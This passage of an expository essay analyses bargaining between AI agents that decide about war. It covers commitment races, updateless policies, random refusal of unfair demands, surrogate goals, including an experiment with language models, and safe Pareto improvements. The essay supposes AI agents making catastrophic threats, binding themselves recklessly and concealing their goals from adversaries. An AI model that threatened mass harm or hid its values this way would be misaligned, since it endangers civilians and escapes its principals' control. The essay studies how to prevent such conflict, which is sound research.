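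In another of his examples, a group with 1 percent of the influence threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority cannot copy this threat. The earlier formula for critical risk shows that the minority will accept much more risk than the majority. With the whole world valued at 1 and its destruction at 0, the minority would rise from 0.01 to 0.5 if the threat worked, so it will accept a risk of destruction of up to 0.49/0.5, or 98 percent. The majority would keep 0.99 by standing firm and 0.5 by yielding, so it will accept a risk of up to 0.49/0.99, or just under 50 percent.

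So far, the minority's advantage comes only from having less to lose. Concern for the victims widens the gap. If the majority also counts the deaths as a loss as large as the value of the whole world, its limit falls to 0.49/1.99, or about 25 percent, while the minority's limit stays at 98 percent if it does not care who dies. Even if builders removed a caring agent's concern for people, an agent that already has a lot would still be at a disadvantage against such a threat because it has more to lose.

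Scruples can put one side at a disadvantage even when nobody makes a threat. Carlsmith's examples are an agent that will not lie or steal, and a winning strategy that requires suffering or tyranny. A caring agent counts that suffering against the strategy, while its rival does not. Carlsmith distinguishes this from an ordinary arms race, in which both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and need only find a way to agree. He imagines locust-like agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Nobody can persuade them to slow down for everyone's benefit, because they see no benefit in it.

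A rival in a war would usually want something more specific, such as territory, and A could give that up in return for the rival sparing civilians. But having to make such concessions is what makes caring about civilians a disadvantage. An agreement to spare civilians would be an even exchange only if both sides cared about them, or if each feared for its own civilians.

A caring agent can therefore copy some of an indifferent agent's strategies but not others. It can build factories and make alliances just as well, and with a policy of refusing threats it can be just as stubborn. But it cannot credibly threaten a massacre unless it is prepared to commit one, which would mean giving up its concern about the costs of war in the situation where that concern matters most.

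Christiano concluded that the assumption is not really true but is a good enough approximation to start from. He thought recklessness was probably not a major problem, because causing human extinction deliberately seems much easier than causing it by accident. He had no strong view about threats in bargaining, but could imagine them being a major problem. He also pointed out that a majority can stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it. This is a good answer when most of the world can act together before the minority is able to carry out its threat, but it is much less useful to two evenly matched states, neither of which is in the majority.

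### Would reputation or foresight stop the race?

People seldom make devastating threats or submit to them, which is some reason to expect the same of AI systems. Reputation partly explains this restraint. Kokotajlo accepts that even a consequentialist will not give in to a bully if it expects more bullying as a result, but he thinks this protection fails when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters too little. Repeated dealings do not guarantee fair terms either. Under the folk theorem of game theory, many arrangements, including very lopsided ones, can be stable when the same parties keep meeting.

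Kokotajlo also expects reputation to restrain AI systems less than people. Some AI bullies may be harder to retaliate against, and an AI may not believe that many powerful agents will pick on it if it gives in. Even among humans, brutal threats and costly fights happen, especially where no authority can prevent them. States are an intermediate case, since they have no authority above them but remember how other states behave in crises.

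Another objection is that capable AIs would foresee the danger, since even humans can tell that two AIs with slightly different standards of fairness might destroy each other. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes AIs to bind themselves before they have thought it through. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, adds that both sides may have been right to risk a war, given what they knew, even if it leaves them both worse off. He also argues that greater ability may not help, because the difficulty comes from other agents rather than from nature, and that AI systems may face high-stakes bargaining long before they are very good at it.

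A common suggestion is that an AI should commit to a fair demand and refuse unfair ones, more often the more unfair they are. In the earlier model, A could accept an offer of 0.2 just under a quarter of the time and fight otherwise. B would get 0.8 when A accepts and 0.4 from war, which averages slightly less than 0.5, so B would do better to offer an even split. DiGiovanni objects that this works only if B chooses its demand in response to A's policy. B may refuse to do so, as A does, to avoid being exploited. The AIs would then have to arrive at the same policy independently, and he sees no good reason to expect that.

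DiGiovanni also discusses a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for two AIs that disagree about fairness. Each starts from the outcome it considers fair, say 100 for each side. If the other refuses, it will accept less, as long as the other also gets slightly less than the fair amount. It might offer 98 for itself and 99 for the other, and then 96 and 98. Unless one side's idea of fairness is very skewed, they should reach a compromise and avoid a war, and neither gains by exaggerating what it considers fair.

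A ruthless AI might still refuse to join the procedure. In DiGiovanni's example, an aligned AI, Friendly, faces a misaligned one, Clippy. Clippy does not find war very costly and is confident that Friendly will back down. It expects that if it joins, Friendly will no longer have to fear the worst kind of war and so will demand more. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded otherwise, which is hard. Friendly's concern for the costs of war therefore weakens its bargaining position even in the design of the safeguard, because Clippy expects to gain from Friendly's fear.

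DiGiovanni nevertheless expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict. Harsh demands are riskier than fair ones because fewer kinds of agents will accept them. In the example at the start, for instance, binding oneself to demand 0.55 is a losing bet once more than half of one's opponents have done the same.

### Choosing a policy before learning the situation

An updateless agent chooses its policy as if it had not yet learned what situation it is in, and then sticks to it. Suppose B threatens war unless A accepts 0.2. A caring agent that considers only what to do now will accept. An updateless one follows the policy that would have been best before it knew whether B would make the threat. If a policy of refusing would have discouraged enough threats, it refuses, even though giving in would now be better by its own values.

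This seems to remove the need for a race. The agent does not have to rush to bind itself, because it can later do whatever a wiser version of its past self would have committed to. It also keeps its concern for people and does not need to pretend otherwise. DiGiovanni thinks such agents might avoid foolish commitments, such as those made without considering another standard of fairness, if they could also prove to others that they were updateless. But if both sides were updateless, neither would let what it learned about the other's demands change its own, so they could still make incompatible demands and end up in conflict.

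In the example with demands of 0.55, suppose A initially estimates that B will bind itself 30 percent of the time, and B initially estimates 40 percent for A. Both estimates are below one-half, so each agent adopts the policy of demanding 0.55. When they meet and discover their mistake, a consequentialist would give way and keep 0.45, but these updateless agents keep to their policies and go to war.

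Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they can get stuck with bad initial beliefs and partly because they more often fail to coordinate. It is also not obvious when an agent should stop learning and settle its policy, since it may know very little if it settles early and may learn something that weakens its position if it waits. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself to anything.

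### The argument that superintelligence would solve the problem

In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could take as long as it liked to decide on its commitments, provided it did not look at the other side's until it had finished. Since the other side would do the same, neither could gain by making an extreme threat early.

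The two sides might still claim more than the whole pie between them, so the post proposed gradual punishments. Suppose each commits to taking 51 percent. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51. Each punishment triggers another, but they shrink at each step. Both sides drop from 50 to 49, then 48, then 47.5, and finally settle at 47. Together they lose 6 percent of the pie instead of all of it.

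The extra punishment makes greedy demands risky. Without it, an AI could claim 70 percent in the hope that its opponent had asked for only 30. If it guessed wrong, it would still keep 49 percent, as much as a modest demand could have secured against that opponent.

However, the losses grow quickly when both sides ask for more. If each demands d percent, each ends up with 200 − 3d. At 55 percent, each keeps 35, which is less than the 40 each could expect from war in the earlier model. With these punishments, the sides do better than that war only if neither demands much more than 53 percent. The post assumed that superintelligent agents would guess each other's demands well enough to stay close to an even split.

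Its author soon became less confident, and on April 13 gave the solution a 75 percent chance of working, because an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately enough for the opponent's threats to affect it. A possibly fatal flaw emerged three days later. An agent could add an exception to its commitments, under which it yields to any opponent that made itself immovable before it could have known about the exception. This avoids pointless fights and seems not to encourage anyone to become immovable, since the agent doesn't yield to opponents that did so because of the exception. But if many agents adopt the exception, agents that committed themselves early and blindly will win, and the race may start again.

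The author still thought that gradual punishments could keep a small disagreement from becoming a disaster. Governments could use them without a superintelligence, by instructing an AI to answer a slightly excessive demand with a slight penalty instead of war. It would be harder for governments to decide without looking at an adversary's weapons and commitments, because they have usually spied on each other for years before a crisis begins, and a government that refused to look could miss a real attack.

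## Designs that keep the concern for costs without inviting threats

An adversary can exploit an AI's concern about war deaths only if that concern changes how the AI responds to threats. A designer might therefore keep the concern and change the AI's rules for responding to demands, or change what an adversary has reason to threaten.

### Counting costs when choosing a policy

The caring agent from the earlier examples, A, counts its own population's costs in full and B's welfare at half weight. Suppose B would normally settle for an even split, but demands 0.7 of the good if it expects A to give in. A values an even split at 0.75, a deal that leaves it with 0.3 of the good at 0.65, and war at 0.6, so if it decides only after the demand arrives, it gives in.

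An AI that chooses a policy beforehand has to ask how its policy affects the number of demands. Each demand it gives in to costs it 0.1 compared with an even split. Each demand that B makes in spite of a policy of refusal leads to war and costs A a further 0.05. Refusal is therefore better if it prevents more than a third of the demands. In general, if giving in costs D, a threat that B carries out costs W more than that, and refusal prevents a share d of threats, refusal does less harm when

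d·D > (1 − d)·W, or d > W/(D + W).

The left side of the first inequality is the harm from the threats that refusal prevents. The right side is the extra harm from the threats that B carries out anyway.

The AI still counts every death, but does so when choosing the policy. Refusal has to prevent a larger share of threats when the threatened harm is greater. Suppose giving in means a loss of 1 and the destruction of a city means a loss of 20. Refusal then has to prevent more than 95 percent of such threats. If B carries out only half of the threats that A refuses, the average loss from a refused threat falls to 10, and the threshold drops to 90 percent. An agent that doesn't care about the city leaves its destruction out of the calculation, so it refuses regardless of these percentages.

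Catastrophic threats are a weak point for these designs. If refusal would prevent only 80 percent of threats against cities, the AI should give in to them. But an AI that refuses small threats and gives in to large ones gives an opponent a reason to make large ones, so the designer has to choose the rules for small and large threats together.

B has to learn of the policy before deciding whether to make a demand, and has to believe that the AI will stick to it even when a city is at stake. The policy also has to settle which facts the AI may act on. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky wrote that an updateless agent never needs to avoid learning anything, because it can respond to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Suppose B mines a dam above a city, then makes its demand. The AI can learn about the mines and still refuse, so B gains nothing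 by laying them. Soto replied that no rule can determine, for every set of beliefs, which facts should change what an agent does. Ignoring the mines protects A against an adversary that studied A's policy before acting, but is a disaster if B never considered the policy and will carry out its threat.

If both sides choose their policies in advance, their demands can still clash, as in a commitment race. A policy of refusing unfair demands therefore needs a standard for telling them from reasonable ones.

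### Refusing unfair demands at random

An AI that has such a standard can use the random refusals mentioned earlier, which are just frequent enough that B does not profit from asking for too much. If a fair deal gives B 0.5 and war gives it 0.4, A should accept a demand for a larger share x with a probability just under

(0.5 − 0.4)/(x − 0.4).

| B demands | A accepts just under | A's population gets on average |
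|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 67% | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 33% | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 0.35 |

In every row B can expect slightly less than 0.5, so it does best to ask for half. If A refused all of these demands, its population would get 0.4 on average, so accepting some of them helps A's population only when B asks for less than 0.6. The caring agent also counts B's people and prefers any share above 0.2 to war, so by its own values it gains from accepting some demands whenever B asks for less than 0.8.

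The AI doesn't need to refuse nearly as often when war would be ruinous for B. If B's losses in a war came to ten times the value of the good, the AI could accept a demand for 0.8 about 97 percent of the time and the demand would still be unprofitable for B. Each such demand would, however, carry about a 3 percent chance of a ruinous war.

The idea grew out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed the procedure described earlier, in which each side accepts less than its fair share only if doing so also leaves the other side worse off. *Cooperative Oracles* later formalized the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

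This version did not involve chance. Yudkowsky added chance in a private discussion, according to the article *Ultimatum game*. When two players divide $10, a responder who considers $5 fair might accept an offer of $4 with a probability of 83 percent. The proposer would then expect $4.98, slightly less than from an even split, and the responder would expect $3.32.

People already behave somewhat like this. In one experiment cited in the same article, responders accepted $5 from 96 percent of proposers, $4 from 79 percent and $3 from 45 percent. A proposer could therefore expect to keep $4.80 by offering $5, $4.74 by offering $4 and only $3.15 by offering $3. People punish very low offers more harshly than they would need to if everyone responded the same way. But this makes sense if some responders accept almost anything, because proposers would otherwise make low offers in the hope of meeting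 one of them.

Caring AIs that always give in would cause the same problem for an AI that refuses at random. Suppose B cannot tell the two kinds apart, and one opponent in ten always accepts a demand for 0.8. The others must then accept it no more than one time in six, or B will gain by making it. If one opponent in four always gives in, the others must refuse every time.

A more serious problem is that Yudkowsky assumed the agents already had a definition of fairness, which he called magical. If B sincerely thinks it deserves 0.51 and A thinks 0.5 is fair, A will refuse about 9 percent of the time, which is a large risk of war over a hundredth of the good. Soto doubts that greater intelligence would lead agents to agree on what is fair, since it would also make them better at tricking each other.

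Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful way to handle disagreement, in which each side gets what the other considers its fair share. If A thinks an even split is fair and B thinks B should get 0.55, they avoid war: A gets 0.45, B gets 0.5, and the remaining 0.05 goes to nobody. But B's opinion of what A deserves no longer affects what B gets, so B could name a tiny share for A out of spite, or threaten to do so. Armstrong had earlier proved that no bargaining solution can avoid waste entirely without giving agents a reason to misstate what they want.

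Random refusal is also hard to verify. B sees only one result, and a single refusal looks the same whether the AI refuses a third of the time or always. B would have to inspect the AI's code or run a copy many times, and both sides would need a source of random numbers that neither controls. If the draw results in refusal, the AI must fight, even though it would rather accept and its government may want to overrule it.

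### Separate rules for attack and defense

A designer could have an AI weigh costs in full before starting or escalating a war, but commit it in advance to resisting an attack. How strong the commitment has to be depends on what resistance can achieve.

Suppose B might seize a district worth 0.3 from A, whose caring agent gives B's people half the weight of its own. The agent counts the loss of the district as 0.15, because B's people gain what its own people lose. A battle would cost each side 0.1, which the agent also counts as 0.15. If A's forces can hold the district 80 percent of the time, fighting saves 0.12 on average, which is 0.03 less than the battle costs. The agent would therefore rather give up the district, but a commitment that outweighs the 0.03 difference is enough to make it fight. If A can only bomb B's cities after the seizure, at the same cost to each side, it recovers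 nothing, so the commitment has to outweigh the full 0.15.

Strategists call the threat to block an attack deterrence by denial, and the threat to hurt the attacker deterrence by punishment. Denial also works better on B in this example. If A defends the district, B has a one-in-five chance of keeping it, which is worth 0.06, and would lose 0.1 in the battle, so B stays out. If B expected only bombing that did 0.1 of damage, it could take the district and still come out 0.2 ahead. To deter B with bombing, A would have to threaten more than 0.3 of damage, mostly to people who had no part in the attack.

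A country can also defend what it has without demanding more. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want an oil-rich desert between them. One option for each country is to give up the desert but build defenses around its existing territory. An AI with separate rules for attack and defense could do this and still be hard to force into further concessions.

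B can check much of this without reading the AI's values. It can count troops and air defenses and locate them by satellite. B would also want assurance that A won't use those forces to attack, which A can give more easily if the forces have a short range or cannot move.

The rule depends on a clear line between attack and defense. If both AIs regard the desert as home territory, each is bound to resist the other as an invader. If the rule lets A strike first when warned that B is about to attack, a false alarm could start a war, but if A has to wait, it may lose the forces it needs to defend itself. B could also take territory in steps too small to trigger the commitment.

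Even a successful defense may only postpone the problem. After its troops fail to take the district, B could threaten to bomb A's cities unless A hands the district over. If the AI again weighs all the costs before escalating, it may give in. There may be no reliable way to block a nuclear missile attack, although the limited counterattack that Lewis described would at least destroy missiles the enemy had not yet fired.

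### Surrogate goals

When B threatens to bomb cities, it usually has no interest in the bombing itself. A surrogate goal is a harmless goal added to draw such threats away from what the agent's principal values. *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, credits the idea to unpublished work Caspar Oesterheld did at the center in 2016. The center is a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems.

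Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, named the surrogate goal and illustrated it with an example. Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. She changes her values so that she also dreads anyone making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out that threat, nobody dies.

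A's government could similarly make its AI care as much about B burning a billion dollars of B's own money as about B spending a billion dollars on bombing A's cities. Carrying out either threat would cost B the same amount. If A's AI gives in to both threats equally often, B has no reason to prefer threatening to bomb. If the AI responds slightly more strongly to the threat to burn money, B would prefer to make that threat.

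Baumann thought the new goal should leave threats about as attractive to B as before. B will make more threats if the goal makes them more attractive, and if it makes them less attractive, B may punish A for adopting it and would aim the punishment at people. B might also threaten the cities and the money together to make the threat stronger. Baumann's remedy is to let the surrogate harm grow without limit, so B can add to the threat by building a larger sphere or burning more money.

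B must also believe that the AI has the goal. Once the AI has it, the AI has a reason to keep it secret, since revealing it invites threats. Baumann therefore suggested announcing the change before making it, or giving an AI the goal from the start, and thought an adversary might be able to verify the goal by simulating the AI. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies private information as another obstacle, because the two sides may not know how attractive each kind of threat is. For example, B might find the money easy to burn one year and hard to spare the next.

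In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to build the goal into language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumors about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. They wanted a model to give in to the threat to burn money exactly as often as it would have given in to the ordinary one.

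Explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked much worse than two other methods. One trained the model further on examples of the desired responses. The other split the task into three separate prompts. The model first checked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version. In the last step, the model did not know that the real threat was harmless, so it had no reason to take it less seriously. The two methods matched the original behavior about equally well, but the three-step method had fewer side effects in other situations.

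These results show that a designer can control how a model responds to a surrogate threat, at least in short written scenarios. The experiment did not test whether adversaries would switch to such threats, because nobody in it chose what to threaten. Oesterheld and colleagues also had to adjust the models' ordinary behavior first. Some models seemed never to give in, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The trained models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now old.

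For an AI that decides about war, surrogate goals have a narrower use than Baumann's example suggests. They can redirect a threat to cause pain, but not a threat to take something by force. If B's army can conquer the district, B has a reason to use it whatever A's AI cares about, and burning money would not win B any land. Surrogate goals also don't improve the terms A gets, because an AI that would have given up the district to save a city will now give it up to stop B from burning its own money.

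### A game in which war becomes harmless

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents play that leaves every side at least as well off as in the original game, however that game would have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate the general idea with the dispute between Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or refrain, and whether to raise an army or send only its leader. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

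| | Both raise armies | Both send only leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If only one country raises an army, it invades the other and gets 5, while its victim gets −5. Each commission therefore raises an army whatever it expects the other to do. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

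The two governments can instead order their commissions to send only leaders and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were worth −3. The commissions now face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. Whenever they would have fought a war, their leaders now make conflicting demands, and each country actually gets 1.

Suppose each commission demands the desert one time in four. They then clash one time in sixteen, and changing the payoff from a clash from −3 to 1 raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The governments don't need to know how often their commissions would clash to see that this is an improvement, because no other outcome changes.

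Each government's order must apply only if the other gives the same one. Otherwise Bobbesia could raise an army against an unarmed Aliceland and get 5. Each side must therefore be able to read the other's orders and rely on the commission to follow them. The commission must also keep treating a harmless clash as a disaster. If it stopped, it could demand the desert every time without risk, and the other country would have been better off not agreeing.

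### Does this preserve bargaining power?

In its April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that safe Pareto improvements of this kind preserve bargaining power. Each side makes the same demands it would have made otherwise, so neither becomes easier to exploit and their demands are no more likely to conflict. The two sides also do not have to agree on what is fair. One of the center's examples is simulated conflict, in which two sides bargain as usual but accept the result of a simulated war if they fail to agree.

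In the earlier bargaining model, a real war is worth 0.4 to each population. A simulated war is worth 0.5 because it has the same odds and kills nobody. If A's caring agent took this into account, it would no longer accept 0.2, since it could get 0.5 on average by refusing. B could no longer extract a harsh settlement, so it would have no reason to take part unless A's agent kept bargaining as though refusal meant real deaths. In that case, A's population would get no better terms than before and would benefit only when the talks failed.

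B might also become greedier, because each side is tempted to demand more when a failed negotiation does little harm. The center discusses two conditions that would prevent this. Participation independence means that each side demands what it would have demanded if the other had stayed out of the arrangement. Foreknowledge independence means that each side demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other would stay out. An agent that raises its demand from 50 to 60 percent because it expects others to join, then sticks to 60 whatever they do, would meet the first condition but not the second. The center has not settled which condition is needed.

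If the stricter condition applies, it matters whether the surrogate goal is adopted before or after the demands are set. An AI that adopts the goal before setting its demands still has something to lose from a threat against that goal. But a government that sets the demands first, knowing that the surrogate goal will protect it, can do so recklessly.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies a related arrangement called renegotiation. Suppose A demands half of a resource, and B demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. They can keep these demands but agree to fight without the device if they clash. Under certain assumptions, each side prefers to join such an arrangement, and neither ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything the other demanded. These assumptions include that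 the sides choose their strategies independently and that neither expects opponents who stay out to bargain harder against it because it joined. Each side must also be able to verify what the other would have done in different circumstances. Clippy was reluctant to join Friendly's safeguard because it required the same check.

A game may have many safe Pareto improvements, and the sides can disagree about which one to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, generated 50,000 random games of each of several sizes. In these games, letting the players pay each other made improvements available much more often but also tended to make choosing between them harder.

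They also found a design that uses an outside investor. In their game of chicken, a crash gives each player −9, and every other outcome gives them a combined 6. The players first play a harmless copy of the game. If they crash in the copy, both swerve in the real game, which gives them 3 each, and each pays the investor 12. Each ends up with −9, as in a real crash, so they have the same reasons for caution as before. In return, the investor pays the players in advance. If each player dares one time in six, the chance of a crash is 1 in 36, so the investor might pay them two-thirds of a unit to share for the chance to collect 24. Two governments could in principle do the same with a war, but only if they would find the debt as painful as the deaths and would actually pay it.

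### Agreements to care about both sides

An AI that cares about both populations puts its country at a disadvantage mainly because the adversary's AI does not. The table uses the earlier bargaining model, with the same caring and uncaring agents, to show what changes when both AIs care. The shares follow the Nash solution. The last column gives how far the two sides can disagree about who would win and still have room for a deal.

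| A's AI | B's AI | A's share | B's share | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | Caring | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Caring | Uncaring | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| Uncaring | Uncaring | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When both AIs care about the costs of war, neither country loses territory as a result, and they can avoid war even if they disagree widely about their chances of winning. When neither AI cares, even the slightest mutual optimism leads to war, which leaves each population with 0.4 on average.

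But each government is tempted to cheat. If B's AI cares, A's population gets 0.65 if A's AI is uncaring and 0.5 if it cares. If B's AI is uncaring, A's population gets at least 0.4 if A's AI is also uncaring, even in a war, and only 0.35 if it cares. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both governments end up with uncaring AIs although they would be safer if both AIs cared.

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a known solution to the prisoner's dilemma when players act through representatives that can read each other's instructions. Each player tells its representative to cooperate if the other's instructions are identical and to defect otherwise. Neither player can then gain by changing its instructions. Similarly, each government could tell its AI to give the other population half weight as long as the other AI does the same.

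If an AI stopped caring about B's losses whenever B cheated, it would poorly protect B's civilians, who are not to blame for their government's decision. A designer could instead make only the AI's bargaining conditional. The AI would refuse harsh terms until B's AI matched its concern, but it would always count B's dead when choosing targets or deciding whether to start a war. B could still exploit that constant concern, for instance by placing its forces among civilians.

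A less demanding agreement would require each AI only to count its own population's costs in full. The two sides would still split the good evenly, and could tolerate a gap of 0.2 between their estimates. A government that secretly switched to an uncaring AI would get 0.55, a gain of 0.05, compared with the 0.15 it could gain by breaking the broader agreement. Inspectors could therefore make cheating unprofitable with smaller penalties.

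Checking that two AIs have identical instructions is easy if they are short programs, but not if they are neural networks trained by different countries. Inspectors would have to compare how the AIs behave, and repeat the comparison whenever either side updated its system. An agreement to care about the costs of war should take effect only after both sides have completed their checks, so that neither commits before it knows what the other has done.

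*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers commitments that others can verify after the fact. Two governments with many small disputes could inspect the records of each dispute and impose a penalty if an AI gave the other side's losses too little weight. This would not help with a single great war, because the people would already be dead when the breach was found.

Governments could also share the costs of war directly by exchanging family members as hostages, as Chamberlain proposed. Neither side would need to inspect an AI to check that the hostages had arrived. The hostages would restrain leaders who had to approve a strike, but they would restrain an AI that could launch one on its own authority only if the AI cared about them.
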